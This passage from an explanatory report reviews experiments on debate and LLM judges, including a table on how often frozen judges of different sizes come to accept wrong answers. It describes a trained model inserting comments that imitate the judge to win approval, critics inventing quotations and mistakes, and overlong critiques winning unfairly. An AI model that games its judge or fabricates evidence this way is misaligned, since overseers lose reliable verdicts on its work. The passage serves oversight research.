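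Without a critic, the stronger model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in nearly every answer. The judge approved more answers while fewer of them were right. With a second copy of the model trained as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The critic's gain in peak accuracy is modest, but avoiding the later decline matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

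Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal after the critique then brought accuracy nearly back to what the normal judge reached with a single critique, which is some of the best evidence that a debate's structure can make up for a weak judge. But critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and mistakes. In early runs with no length limit, critics won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the team had to cap them at 150 words or fewer. Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was slow, even when the team used the answer key to reward it.

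It is also unclear how much the capability gap matters compared with the judge's own ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, with a frozen model judging their answers. The gap was larger between a 3B judge and the 0.5B model than between a 7B judge and the 1.5B model. But the 3B judge was about 3.5 times faster to reach the point of accepting half the wrong answers it would once have rejected. If the gap were what mattered, it should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge.

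| Judge of the 0.5B model | Wrong answers accepted before training, % | Wrong answers accepted late in training, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45 | 99 |
| 3B | 27 | 86 |
| 7B | 16 | 47 |

Wang had only 12 pairs of models and could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy. In all but one pair, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about far weaker judges. Even a judge with more than 15 times as many weights as the model it supervised came to accept nearly half of that model's wrong answers.
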